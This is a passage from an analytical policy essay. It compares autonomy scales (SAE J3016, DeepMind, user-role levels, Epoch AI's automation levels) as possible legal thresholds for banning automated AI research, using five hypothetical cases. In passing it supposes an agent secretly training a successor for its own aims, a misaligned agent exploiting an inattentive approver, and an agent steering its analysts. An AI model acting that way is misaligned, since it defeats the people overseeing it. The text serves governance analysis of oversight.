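To apply J3016 to research, we need a counterpart for the driving task. The nearest is running a project once somebody has chosen its question, which means writing code, launching and monitoring experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Choosing the question, or deciding to build the next model on the answer, would be strategic, like choosing a destination.

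Strategic choices don't affect a system's level under J3016 because they fall outside the driving task. SAE International notes that this is true even when software plans a delivery fleet's timing, routes and destinations for purposes its operator has defined. A research scale with the same exclusion would leave out the decisions that the proposed bans are mostly about. It could give the same level to a system that picks its own goals and one that works on a goal set by a scientist.

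Steering and speed control have no good counterparts in AI research. Every car needs both, so a feature that takes over one leaves the driver with the other. Coding and running experiments might be the closest equivalents, but some projects need hardly any new code. The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 would therefore be arbitrary for research, though a ban would be unlikely to use it.

Watching the road transfers better to AI research, where the question becomes whether the AI reads the results and responds to them without a person checking. But a hazard on the road is usually visible to anyone who looks, while a flaw in an experiment can look like success. If test questions leak into the training data, for example, the score goes up, and a person watching the scores closely sees only an improvement.

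### Fallback when a training run goes wrong

Suppose a model's error suddenly climbs overnight during a large training run. If the software alerts an engineer, who is expected to restart the run from the last saved copy, the arrangement resembles Level 3. If an agent can stop the run safely whether or not anyone answers, it resembles Level 4.

A training run can reach a minimal risk condition more easily than a car can. A car that stops in the wrong place can cause a crash, while a paused run mostly wastes expensive computing time. Almost any laboratory could write a script that pauses a run when the error climbs, so regulators would learn little from the fallback question about how capable or dangerous the system was.

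Other failures don't end when the run stops. If the new model turns out to have a dangerous ability, its weights already exist, so a sensible minimal risk condition would have to include locking them away and withdrawing the agents' access. In the experiment with the farming cooperative, the agent steered its analysts while working exactly as its instructions intended, so there was no failure to trigger a fallback.

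J3016 helps classify driving systems that have people on call. A remote assistant gives a driverless car information or advice when it meets something it can't handle, for example by telling it that the object in its lane is an empty bag. The car still does all the driving and remains at Level 4. If the feature sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, it is at Level 3. Remote assistance is now a job, and AVSC (2026), an industry consortium affiliated with SAE, published training guidance for it in August.

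The distinction between a remote assistant and a fallback-ready user would be useful to a research inspector. An engineer who answers an agent's question about which dataset to use is like a remote assistant, while one the laboratory relies on to take over a failing run is like a fallback-ready user. A statute that required only "human involvement" would treat both engineers the same.

### The design domain and the five cases

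For an agent, the counterpart of the design domain is what the laboratory lets it work on and use: which data, how much computing, which parts of the training code, whether it can reach the internet, and how long it can run. The four-stage model lacked a way to describe how much choice the machine has, and these limits provide one. Under J3016, features at Levels 3 and 4 should also enforce the limits of their domain. A laboratory could do the same with access controls and spending caps, which an inspector could check before a project began.

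The level shows only whether a feature's domain is limited, not what the limits are. A driverless shuttle on an enclosed track and a driverless taxi in a busy city are both at Level 4. The drafters therefore say that an accurate description of a feature must give both its level and its domain, which together they call a usage specification.

The following classification takes the level from the arrangement's design, as J3016 requires.

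| Case | Who watches the results | Who handles a failure | Domain | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | The researcher | The researcher | One piece of code | 0 or 1 |
| Settings search | The program, if it responds to results at all | The program, if it can stop safely | A few settings | 0 or 4 |
| One-sentence goal | The agent | Unclear | Whatever the agent can use for a week | 3 or 4 |
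| Veto window | The manager on paper, the agents in practice | Unclear | The training pipeline | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Self-succession | The system | The system | Everything needed to build a successor | 4, or 5 if no limits remain |

The code suggestions are at Level 0 if each one is like a warning light, which informs the driver but does none of the driving. They are at Level 1 if drafting code counts as a sustained share of the work.

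A settings search that works through a fixed list of 1,000 combinations, whatever the results, is like old cruise control and belongs at Level 0. A search that uses earlier results to choose the next trial responds to events, and could be at Level 4 in a very small domain. A ban that started at Level 3, where California's permit requirement starts, would allow the first and forbid the second, although laboratories have long used both without trouble. If the ban also referred to the domain, it could allow both and still cover the one-sentence goal.

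J3016 gives a more sensible result for self-succession than the older scales do. On those scales, the system's developer could claim a lower level by presenting the off switch as a veto or as shared monitoring. Under J3016, passengers in some driverless cars can pull an emergency stop lever without changing the feature's level. By the same reasoning, an off switch would not make the people in the self-succession case the system's supervisors.

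The veto window has the Tesla problem too. If the laboratory's procedures require the manager to supervise the agents and examine every change, she has the role of a Level 2 driver, even if she never opens a batch. If they require her only to respond when the agents flag something, the arrangement is at Level 3. A laboratory could switch between the levels by rewriting a paragraph of its procedures, and AI companies, which already rate their own research automation, would have a reason to do so.

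The British wording is harder to satisfy with oversight that exists only on paper, because the test is whether anyone is monitoring with a view to immediate intervention. A manager with 24 hours to look at 200 changes probably isn't, so the veto window would count as autonomous, as would the one-sentence goal and the adaptive settings search. But the Act also requires that the vehicle can travel safely and legally, which depends on an agreed idea of safe driving. Regulators have one from a century of licensing drivers and investigating crashes, but they have nothing comparable for a research agent that runs unattended for a week.

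J3016's rule about prototypes would also have awkward effects if a legislature applied it to research. If a laboratory said openly that it was building an agent to do research unsupervised, the agent would count as Level 4 from its first trial, however closely people watched it. The laboratory could not then use temporary supervision to avoid the ban. But the ban could also forbid the supervised trials that might show whether the agent was safe, while a rival that kept quiet about the same plan could carry on.

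## DeepMind's autonomy levels and later scales for AI agents

AI researchers took the SAE levels as a model for grading AI in general. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) hoped that numbered levels would clarify debates about AI policy, as they thought the SAE levels had done for cars. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The paper grades capability and autonomy separately, with one scale for what a system can do and another for how people work with it, whereas the Beijing statement blurs the two.

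### Performance, generality and autonomy

The capability scale compares a system with people. An "Emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. A system at any grade can be narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is superhuman but narrow. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, because they wrote competent short essays but were still weak at most tasks. A September 2025 revision renamed the "Virtuoso" grade "Exceptional" but did not change the autonomy levels.

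| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Risks listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | Typing in a text editor | None beyond those that already exist |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and AI does mundane parts | Checking grammar | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Generating code, summarising documents | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
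| 3. Collaborator | A person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training at chess with an AI | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | AI drives the work and a person gives guidance or does subtasks | Advancing scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Mass job losses, society-wide ennui, less sense of human exceptionalism |
| 5. Agent | AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants, "not yet unlocked" | Misalignment, concentration of power |

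Morris and colleagues cite the Sheridan–Verplank levels and the four-stage model as predecessors, but consider them too focused on how much control a designer gives up to the computer. Their own levels describe the relationship between the person and the AI. They agree with Shneiderman that high automation and high human control can go together, but their levels run along a single line from a person doing everything to a fully autonomous AI, which leaves no place for a system that is high on both.

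"Levels of AGI" mainly argues that capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level people use. It predicts that Level 4 will become likely with Expert AGI, and Level 5 with Exceptional AGI or better. People may still prefer a lower level. A learner driver, for example, needs to drive the car herself, even if fully self-driving cars are widely available.

### Banning a capability or an arrangement

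Suppose a cautious laboratory has a model that could train its successor unaided, but uses it only for code suggestions. A reckless laboratory gives a much weaker model full control of a training pipeline, and the model mostly breaks things. The Sanders–Casar bill would apply to the cautious laboratory because it would ban capabilities, while a rule that requires human approval would apply to the reckless one because it would ban giving a model that much control.

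The argument for banning the capability is that arrangements for using a model can change quickly. The cautious laboratory could switch off its approval requirements in an evening, and a thief who copied the model's weights would have no reason to keep them. But capability is harder to establish, and a laboratory may have to train and test a model before it knows whether the ban covers it. Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark, and hesitate to say what share of tasks a system must pass to qualify for a grade. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google, offers a framework for measuring capability and criticises existing tests for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people.

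A laboratory can more easily know its arrangement in advance, because it decides who has to approve what. Some companies already grade arrangements separately for internal purposes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes an "Allowed Autonomy Level", which records how much accountability an organisation will accept for an AI application. A prosecutor could not observe that willingness directly, but could check some of the properties that go with it. At the third of the scale's five levels, for example, people can interrupt the agent and reverse what it does.

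### The five cases and the role words

| Case | DeepMind autonomy level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | 2, or perhaps 1 | Code generation is a listed example of Level 2, but completing a line may be a mundane part of the task |
| Settings search | 0, or perhaps 1 | The program contains no AI model, but a person doesn't do everything |
| One-sentence goal | 2, 3 or 4 | The agent waits for a goal, shares the project with the researcher who sets it, and drives the week's experiments |
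| Veto window | 4 or 5 | The agents drive the work, and the manager may give feedback or do nothing |
| Self-succession | 5 | Nobody takes part |

The settings search gets a low level because Level 0 depends on whether the work involves AI, a criterion the older scales lack. That criterion would suit a ban on AI research automation, but it also moves the argument to the definition of AI. Morris and colleagues count simple rule-based systems as narrow AI on their capability scale, so an inspector could argue for Level 1 if the program picks each trial by a rule.

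An agent that receives a one-sentence goal on Monday and works until Friday could fit three different levels because the role words overlap. A "consultant" acts only when a person calls on it, which is true of this agent. A "collaborator" is an equal, but the scale gives no measure of equality. In the Claude Code sessions Anthropic studied, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. One inspector could call that an equal partnership, and another could call Claude an "expert" that takes guidance from a person.

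Even the listed example for Level 4 is disputable. When a biologist asks AlphaFold for a protein's structure, the program does substantial work at her request, which fits the definition of a consultant. The prediction may be far beyond her own ability, but the autonomy levels are not supposed to measure capability.

Self-succession has a loophole as a legal test. Morris and colleagues also describe a Level 5 system as able to act in line with human intentions without continuous oversight and to identify when to consult people. If a system secretly trained a successor to pursue its own aims, its developer could argue that the system had never met the definition of Level 5. A statute that adopted the whole description would then cover a well-behaved system but arguably miss a dangerous one.

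### Levels defined by the user's role

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines its levels by the user's role rather than the AI's. In the essay, University of Washington researchers Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision, defining it as how far a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They give the example of an agent that is asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI, with the same model and tools at every level. At the lowest level it suggests search terms while the user does the research, and at the highest it returns a finished report.

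| Level and user's role | What the user does | Control the agent must have | Example from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | The user must call on the agent or approve its actions | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Either side can hand over control | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3. Consultant | Gives expertise and preferences, and requests changes | A way to collect detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
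| L4. Approver | Helps when the agent is stuck or needs permission | Requests for approval before consequential actions | Devin, a coding agent |
| L5. Observer | Reads the activity logs | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist |

Both scales use the words "consultant" and "collaborator", but for different things. On the DeepMind scale, by Morris and colleagues, the words describe the AI, which is a consultant at Level 2 and a collaborator at Level 3. On the user-role scale, by Feng and colleagues, they describe the person, who is a collaborator when working with an L2 agent and a consultant when working with an L3 agent. A statute that banned agents "above consultant level" would have to name the scale.

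The user-role levels are easier to check than the DeepMind levels because they require particular controls. An inspector can see whether the software lets the user take over and whether it has a button for approving an action. Self-succession is plainly at L5, because its only control is an off switch, which every L5 agent has. The code suggestions are at L1. The settings search falls outside the scale because it has no AI model, and Feng and colleagues define an agent as software that includes at least one.

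The one-sentence goal closely resembles their example of an L5 agent, which takes one request and returns a complete report. The agent would be L4 if it had to ask permission for consequential actions, and L3 if it consulted the researcher on its plan. The facts of the case include neither, so L5 fits best. The same arrangement could be as low as Level 2 on the DeepMind scale.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent can use. Their example is an agent that can only use a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision. It has high autonomy and low agency, and so would a settings search if it contained an AI model. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) grades agency on a separate five-level scale and treats reversibility as part of it, because whether people can undo an action doesn't depend on who authorised it. For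 example, a manager's approval doesn't make a bad change to a training pipeline easier to reverse.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party certify the maximum level at which an agent can operate. The third party could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The third party would run private tests before granting the certificate. Much as in Britain's scheme for self-driving cars, the developer would not make the final classification.

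A certificate would give a laboratory good notice, but only for one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. In the veto window, the agents change the pipeline that trains new models, so each model they helped to produce would need a new certificate before it could replace them. The delay might usefully slow self-improvement, but it would also give laboratories an incentive to describe large changes as minor.

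Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent's level by first giving it no help from a user. If it succeeds on enough of the tasks alone, it is at L5. If it fails, the testers add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds, and the help it needed sets its level. An agent can fail the first round because its developer made it wait for permission or because it isn't good enough to finish. The test therefore mixes design with capability, which Feng and colleagues set out to separate. For example, an agent that never consults anyone might be rated L3 because it isn't competent enough to succeed without consultation.

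An L4 agent's users can also choose which actions need approval. If a laboratory chose almost none, an agent with an L4 certificate would behave much like an L5 agent. A legal version of the scale would have to specify which actions need approval, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to work out which actions are consequential. They also point out that an L4 agent can be as risky as an L5 agent if it needs only one simple approval to reach the same result. L4 is therefore a doubtful safety threshold unless the approver is likely to refuse.

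### One manager and many agents

On the user-role scale, the veto window falls between L4 and L5. An L4 agent asks for approval before a consequential action, but these agents merge their changes if the manager does nothing. An L5 agent gives its user no control except an off switch, but this manager can also reject a batch. On the DeepMind scale, the arrangement is at Level 4 if the manager guides the agents and at Level 5 if she leaves them alone, so the laboratory might not know the level until the 24 hours had passed. The user-role scale depends on the software's controls, which the laboratory can check beforehand.

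If the laboratory required approval for every change, each agent would clearly be at L4. If 20 agents each requested ten approvals a day, the manager would again have 200 changes to check. With 200 agents she would have 2,000 to check, which leaves 14.4 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Every agent would still be at L4, because the level describes the relationship between one agent and its user. Feng and colleagues recognise the danger of "meaningless rubber stamping" and warn that a misaligned agent could exploit an inattentive user to get risky actions approved, but they leave both as open questions. A certificate could in principle limit the number of agents per approver, which would be easy to audit.

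The definition of a user creates a larger gap. The user is whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. If a coordinating agent assigns the work and approves each change, the agents under it are at L4 even though no person has approved anything. The manager in the veto window may not be a user if the agents receive their tasks from other agents. A legislature that borrowed these levels would have to specify that the user must be human.

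*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) covers groups of agents more directly. Its six levels are based on what a system has the right to do without a person involved at the moment of action. Agents can use tools from the third level, take actions from the fourth and delegate to other agents from the fifth. Oversight changes as the levels rise, until one person watches a fleet of agents and has a kill switch. The agents in the veto window merge changes with nobody present, so they would be at least at the fourth level. An inspector could check these rights in the laboratory's access settings, but the settings would not show whether the person watching the fleet understood what the agents were doing.

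### Scoring agents by their code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues tried to grade agents by reading the code that runs them, which avoids the cost and risk of letting them act. They scored applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents, as low, middle or high autonomy on five attributes. Two concern impact (what actions the agent can take and how far its environment confines it), and three concern oversight (how the agents interact, whether they consult a person, and whether people can see what they are doing).

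Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven got the highest autonomy score for human involvement, meant for agents that never consult the user. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools to the framework. The exercise tested whether raters read the code in the same way. Cihon and colleagues left for later work whether the scores predict how the agents behave when they run.

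The scores for human involvement have problems that a laboratory could exploit. Cihon and colleagues gave the lowest autonomy score to an AutoGen setting that makes an agent ask for human input after every step. But if the developer has also written an automatic reply, the agent can continue after a delay without that input, so the person has only a limited time to veto the step. An application can also have one agent that talks to a person while many others work without consulting anyone. Dream Team and GraphRAG, two of the ten applications, had roughly this structure, yet the agreed scores for human involvement put Dream Team at the highest autonomy and GraphRAG at the lowest.

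### Other scales and their validation

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE levels into an autonomy scale from A.0 to A.5 and adds three scales, for an agent's effect on its environment, the complexity of its goals and the range of its abilities. The environment scale usefully separates AlphaGo, which can only affect a game of Go, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, which can operate a computer, although both are at A.3 for autonomy. The goal scale could also separate the settings search, which pursues one goal directly, from the one-sentence goal, where the agent has to break its task into parts.

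The effect scale works less well for AI research. Its highest grades go to agents that act on physical objects, such as Waymo's cars at E.4. A system that trained its successor entirely inside a data centre might get no more than E.3, the highest grade for a simulated environment, though a training pipeline isn't really a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profiled their four example systems themselves, so the profiles illustrate the scales but don't show that other raters would agree.

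Mirsky's scale, which *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies, can give an agent a lower level because it has worse judgement. The third level requires an agent to recognise when a task is beyond it and hand over to a person. The agents in the study sent emails, managed files and ran commands, but could not reliably tell when to stop, so they reached only the second level. A ban that began at the third level would allow these agents but forbid a more careful agent with the same powers.

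Some newer studies report how well raters agree, with mixed results. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), raters used five levels to classify developers' written explanations of how much AI autonomy they would accept. Agreement was 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Raters agreed less when classifying actual work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two of the researchers graded how much 20 participants had delegated to AI, also on five levels, and gave the same grade to only 10 of them. The other 10 pairs of grades were one level apart. A disagreement matters for a legal threshold only if the two grades fall on opposite sides of it. If the ten disagreements were spread evenly over the four boundaries between levels, the raters would disagree about whether a given threshold had been crossed in two or three of the 20 sessions.

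The same two raters agreed more often when they coded planning, implementation, review and outcome separately. They agreed on 73 of the 80 codes, so they matched on all four for at least 13 of the 20 participants. They were answering different questions in the two exercises, but this is some evidence that dividing work into stages need not make classification less reliable.

Grading what AI can do isn't obviously easier than grading how people and AI share the work. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how far AI could automate various job tasks and how much human involvement was feasible. Their agreement was modest (alpha of 0.539 and 0.511, respectively), even though the researchers reviewed the ratings to keep them close together.

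*AgentStripes* (2026) has judges rate the code repositories of AI agents on many separate items, and it labels any item with an alpha below 0.667 "experimental". The item on whether an agent's consequential actions are under control reached 0.74, which is enough to pass but probably well below what a criminal court would want. A regulator could likewise test each part of a scale on real laboratory records before attaching penalties to it.

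## Scales made for research work and how people have rated with them

Engineers and computer scientists made the earlier scales for undersea machines, cars and software agents, so a regulator would have to adapt them to research. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published a scale for the work of AI laboratories. By September Anthropic had graded itself on it, and in November Apollo Research proposed the scale as a basis for reports to government.

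### Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5

The scale began as a forecasting tool. Forecasters usually predict when AI will be able to do AI research by extending trends in things that are easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks that models can finish. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes tracking research tasks instead. O\*NET is an American database that describes about 1,000 jobs by the tasks and skills they involve. The job it lists that is closest to AI lab researcher begins with the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything the researcher does.

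The new list has over sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle. The fourth category, for example, has three parts: monitoring training and test runs, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping the company's public services reliable. Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI systems automate it. Later users write the ratings as AL0 to AL5, for "automation level".

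| Level | Name | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Adds nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing a write-up | The same work in the same way as before |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task to a meaningful degree | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the calls and stitches the pieces together |
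| AL4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects the course and approves outputs |
| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the task end to end | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and hopes somebody will develop better methods, such as internal benchmarks. Subjective ratings are an acceptable start for a forecaster, who mainly needs next year's ratings to mean the same as this year's.

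The scale's lower levels depend on how useful the AI is, and its upper levels on how little the person does. These usually change together, but they would not if a laboratory let a weak agent run a task unsupervised for a week and the agent produced nothing of value. That agent would fit both AL0 ("adds nothing") and AL5 ("little or no human involvement"). A legislature would presumably want it rated AL5, because a training pipeline run by an incompetent agent is still out of human control.

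Any figure for the share of research that AI leads also depends on how finely the work is divided. Epoch AI splits a task if its parts would plausibly become automated at very different times, and divides more finely where researchers disagree about how far a task depends on "taste". Other divisions would be just as reasonable. If a list has 60 tasks and AI leads 15 of them, the share is 25%. Splitting five of those 15 into three parts each would raise the share to 36%, even though AI would be doing the same work.

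A list of what human researchers do may also go out of date. Future systems might not need to write memos summarising their findings, for example, if they can communicate with other systems another way. Epoch AI warns that a list based on human workflows could miss the relevant work entirely if AI makes progress by very different routes. A statute tied to the 2026 list would then depend on ratings of tasks that nobody performed.

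### The five cases on Epoch AI's scale

Because the scale grades tasks, each of the five arrangements needs a grade for its main task, and the one-sentence goal needs two.

| Case | Task | Level | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | Writing the training code | AL2 | AL3 if accepted suggestions make up large chunks of the code |
| Settings search | Choosing and running the trials | AL0 | AL5 if the program counts as AI |
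| One-sentence goal | Designing and running the experiments | AL4 | AL5 if reading a weekly summary isn't supervision |
| One-sentence goal | Choosing the next goal | AL0 | AL2 or higher if the summary helps her choose |
| Veto window | Proposing, testing and merging changes | AL4 | AL5 if the manager lets batches through unread |
| Self-succession | Training, testing and promoting the successor | AL5 | None |

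A ban starting at AL4 would sort these cases better than a rule based on the four-stage model. It would forbid the unsupervised experiments in the one-sentence-goal case and allow the settings search, whereas a rule based on the four stages could do both only with a fine argument about the word "analysis". The AL4 ban avoids that argument because AL0, like the lowest level of DeepMind's scale, depends on whether the work uses AI at all.

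A court's definition of AI could easily remove that advantage. Many search programs build a statistical model of the results so far and use it to pick the next trial. If a court decided that such a model was AI, the search would move from AL0 to AL5, because it already runs from start to finish without a person. No modest change to the definition would give it a level in between.

Adjectives define most of the other boundaries. The step from AL3 to AL4 depends on whether direction was "close" or the request was "high-level", and on whether AI did "large chunks" of the task or "most" of it. The step to AL5 depends on how much involvement is "little". The one-sentence goal is plainly a high-level request, but AL4 also describes a person who supervises, corrects the course and approves outputs, and this researcher reads one summary a week. The laboratory could easily strengthen its claim to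 AL4 by having her reply "approved", though she would know no more about the experiments.

### Other scales for research

Takahashi's scale for laboratory science has seven levels. *AutoResearch AI* grades each of five workflow stages from L0 to L4. *The Agentic Researcher* describes its levels as not mutually exclusive.

Overlapping levels can describe how people work, since one researcher may use AI in several ways in a day. But it is hard to base a legal threshold on them, because a laboratory could truthfully place the same project both above and below the threshold. Grading five stages separately has the same problem as the four-stage model, because a ban would have to divide 3,125 possible profiles into legal and illegal.

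The level numbers don't match between scales either. L4 is the highest level in *AutoResearch AI*, while AL4 is the second highest on its scale.

### Anthropic's index of its own work

Anthropic applied the AL scale to its own research and development in September 2026, in *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude was at "AI leads" (AL4) for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the work Anthropic measured was at "operating fully autonomously" (AL5).

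By these figures, more than 64% of the work is at AL3, just below the level that a ban might use as its threshold. The share led by AI would be about 39% if a stricter rater moved one in five of the AL3 tasks up to AL4, and about 21% if a more lenient rater moved one in five of the AL4 tasks down. The company's legal position could therefore depend on how a rater interprets "close direction".

Anthropic notes that it used its own models as raters. This allowed it to grade far more work than people could read, but it also means that a Claude model judges how much another Claude model did, and both may make the same mistakes. A team at the Zhongguancun Academy, a Chinese institute, had a similar problem when it built a benchmark with the help of language models. It reports in *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) that leaving the models to improve the benchmark by themselves was not enough, because they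 could repeat earlier assumptions and overlook correlated errors. Human experts had to settle the disagreements.

The rise from under 1% to 26% is more reliable than either number alone, because a rater with the same bias in both months would still detect a change of that size. So the index is useful evidence that people at Anthropic are delegating more. A prosecutor would need to show that a particular project was at AL4 on a particular day, and the index would be much weaker evidence of that.

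Other companies' figures may not be comparable with Anthropic's, which describe how autonomously its agents work. OpenAI has used the same task list, but Pistillo and colleagues note that it reports how often its agents succeed at each category of task and gives no automation levels. Success rates measure capability, which can differ from autonomy because a company may still give people a task that its agents can do, or give agents sole charge of a task at which they often fail.

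### Nine contributors rate one project

The same Chinese team provides some evidence on whether people agree when they grade research. It used agents throughout the development of a small language model with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Nine of the team's core contributors then rated how autonomous the agents had been in 11 categories of task, and *ZGCM-1* prints all 99 ratings.

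The team used its own five-level scale. At L1, people run the workflow and AI helps with single steps. At L2, AI carries out workflows people have defined. At L3, it adapts and manages routine work, but people approve consequential decisions. At L4, it plans, executes and revises its work within objectives people have set. At L5, it also chooses the objectives and coordinates work across the stages of research.

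Contributors had a written description of every level for every task, which is more guidance than Epoch AI's rubric gives. At L1 for model evaluation, people choose the benchmarks, design the procedures and inspect the results. At L4, AI designs and validates further tests and investigates the model's weaknesses by itself. The settings search fits L2, which covers "predefined parameter sweeps".

After the individual ratings, the team agreed on one level for each task. The next table sets the two side by side.

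| Task | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Level the team assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | L3 |
| Data acquisition | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Synthetic data generation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | L3 |
| Model architecture design | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | L2 |
| Learning algorithm design | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | L2 |
| Experimentation and monitoring | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 | L4 |
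| Operator design (low-level computing routines) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Training and inference framework design | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | L3 |
| Resource platform management | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Model evaluation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | L3 |
| Deployment engineering | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | L4 |

Two contributors picked at random gave the same task the same level about 53% of the time. Fleiss' kappa for the ratings is about 0.31, which somewhat understates agreement on an ordered scale because it counts a one-level difference as complete disagreement.

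To apply a ban, people need to agree only on which side of its line a task falls. If the line lay between L3 and L4, two randomly chosen contributors would agree about 77% of the time. All nine would agree on only four of the 11 tasks, putting data cleaning, the two design tasks for models and algorithms, and framework design below the line.

Raters agree far more on a line between L4 and L5, since only one of the 99 ratings is L5. But that agreement is easy to reach while nobody is close to the line. The hard arguments would begin once agents proposed research objectives that people merely accepted.

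The team's consensus ratings were sometimes lower than the majority's. Most contributors rated six tasks at L4 or above, but the team assigned L4 to only two of them. It gave lower ratings to data acquisition, operator design, resource management and model evaluation. Seven of the nine contributors had rated model evaluation L4. The team rated data acquisition L3, a rating no contributor had given it.

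This change may be justified, because the rubric warns that autonomy in a narrow subtask doesn't amount to autonomy across the whole category, and a discussion could bring out exceptions that individuals had overlooked. The team also had no legal reason to choose low ratings. A company that faced a ban at L4 would have one, and it would benefit from a meeting that reduced six majority ratings to two.

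Some contributors also differed consistently from the rest. One rated seven of the 11 tasks at L4 or above and another rated only two that high, so the share of tasks led by AI could be 64% or 18%, depending on which of them an inspector asked. The second person gave model evaluation L1, three levels below most colleagues. Perhaps these two people saw different parts of the project. That would make their ratings better as individual testimony, but it wouldn't help an inspector who can do only a limited number of interviews.

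*ZGCM-1* describes the ratings as contributor judgments, not standardised measurements. The raters were colleagues assessing their own project, and outsiders might have rated it more or less consistently. A proper test of consistency would give independent raters the same laboratory records and scale, then measure how often they agreed. No one appears to have run such a test on a research scale yet, although it would be fairly cheap.

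The project also shows why human direction can be hard to identify in practice. The team's agent platform records its meetings, summarises what people said, and sends the resulting tasks to other agents. Suppose a researcher remarks in a meeting that a different mix of data might be worth trying, and an agent starts the experiment soon afterwards. The work may have had close human direction, because she supplied the idea. Alternatively, the agent may have treated a passing comment as an instruction, and she may have learned of this only from the results. The AL scale would fit either account, and the meeting transcript would support both.

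### Closed loops inside a total

A company might be able to accurately report the share of its work that AI leads without revealing much about recursive self-improvement. Suppose it has 20 lines of research, each with five tasks: choosing a question, designing the experiment, writing the code, running the experiment and interpreting the results, and deciding what to do with the answer. AI leads 26 of these 100 tasks.

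Two companies could both report 26% even if only one has a closed loop. In the first, the 26 tasks AI leads are spread out, with one or two in each line, so people still lead at least three tasks in every line. In the second, they are concentrated, so AI leads all 25 tasks in five of the lines and one task in a sixth.

The total can mislead even more than this. A company that reports 5% could have a closed loop, while one that reports 80%, with AI leading four tasks in every line, could have none.

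The total number of AI-led tasks would be a fairly safe guide if those tasks fell at random among the 100, because the chance that even one line of research would close would then be under 2%. But automation comes in patterns. In the Chinese project it followed the type of task. Agents were rated high for running experiments and low for designing architectures and learning algorithms, so a line that needed new algorithms would stay open. In other cases it follows the project. Agents may take over every task at once in a line with a clear score, such as making training code run faster, but none in a neighboring line that depends on taste. Only the second pattern produces loops early, and the overall share looks the same under both.

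Pistillo and colleagues make this objection to Anthropic's index, which reports only aggregate shares. They recommend that companies report an automation level for each category of task on a standard list, and flag every line of research in which AI leads every task. Policymakers could then see whether automated loops were running in parallel long before a company had handed all its research over to AI.

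The flag is the more important part of this remedy. Without it, levels for each category of task might show that AI leads a quarter of experiment design and a third of coding, but not whether it leads both in the same project.

Companies would need a definition of a line of research before they could apply the flag, and a loose one would be easy to exploit. A laboratory could add a sixth task to each line, such as a monthly strategy memo that a person writes, so that no line counted as wholly AI-led. It could also merge a closed line with an open one that shares its code. An inspector could partly prevent this by following the results and asking whether any human work was needed for one round to lead to the next.

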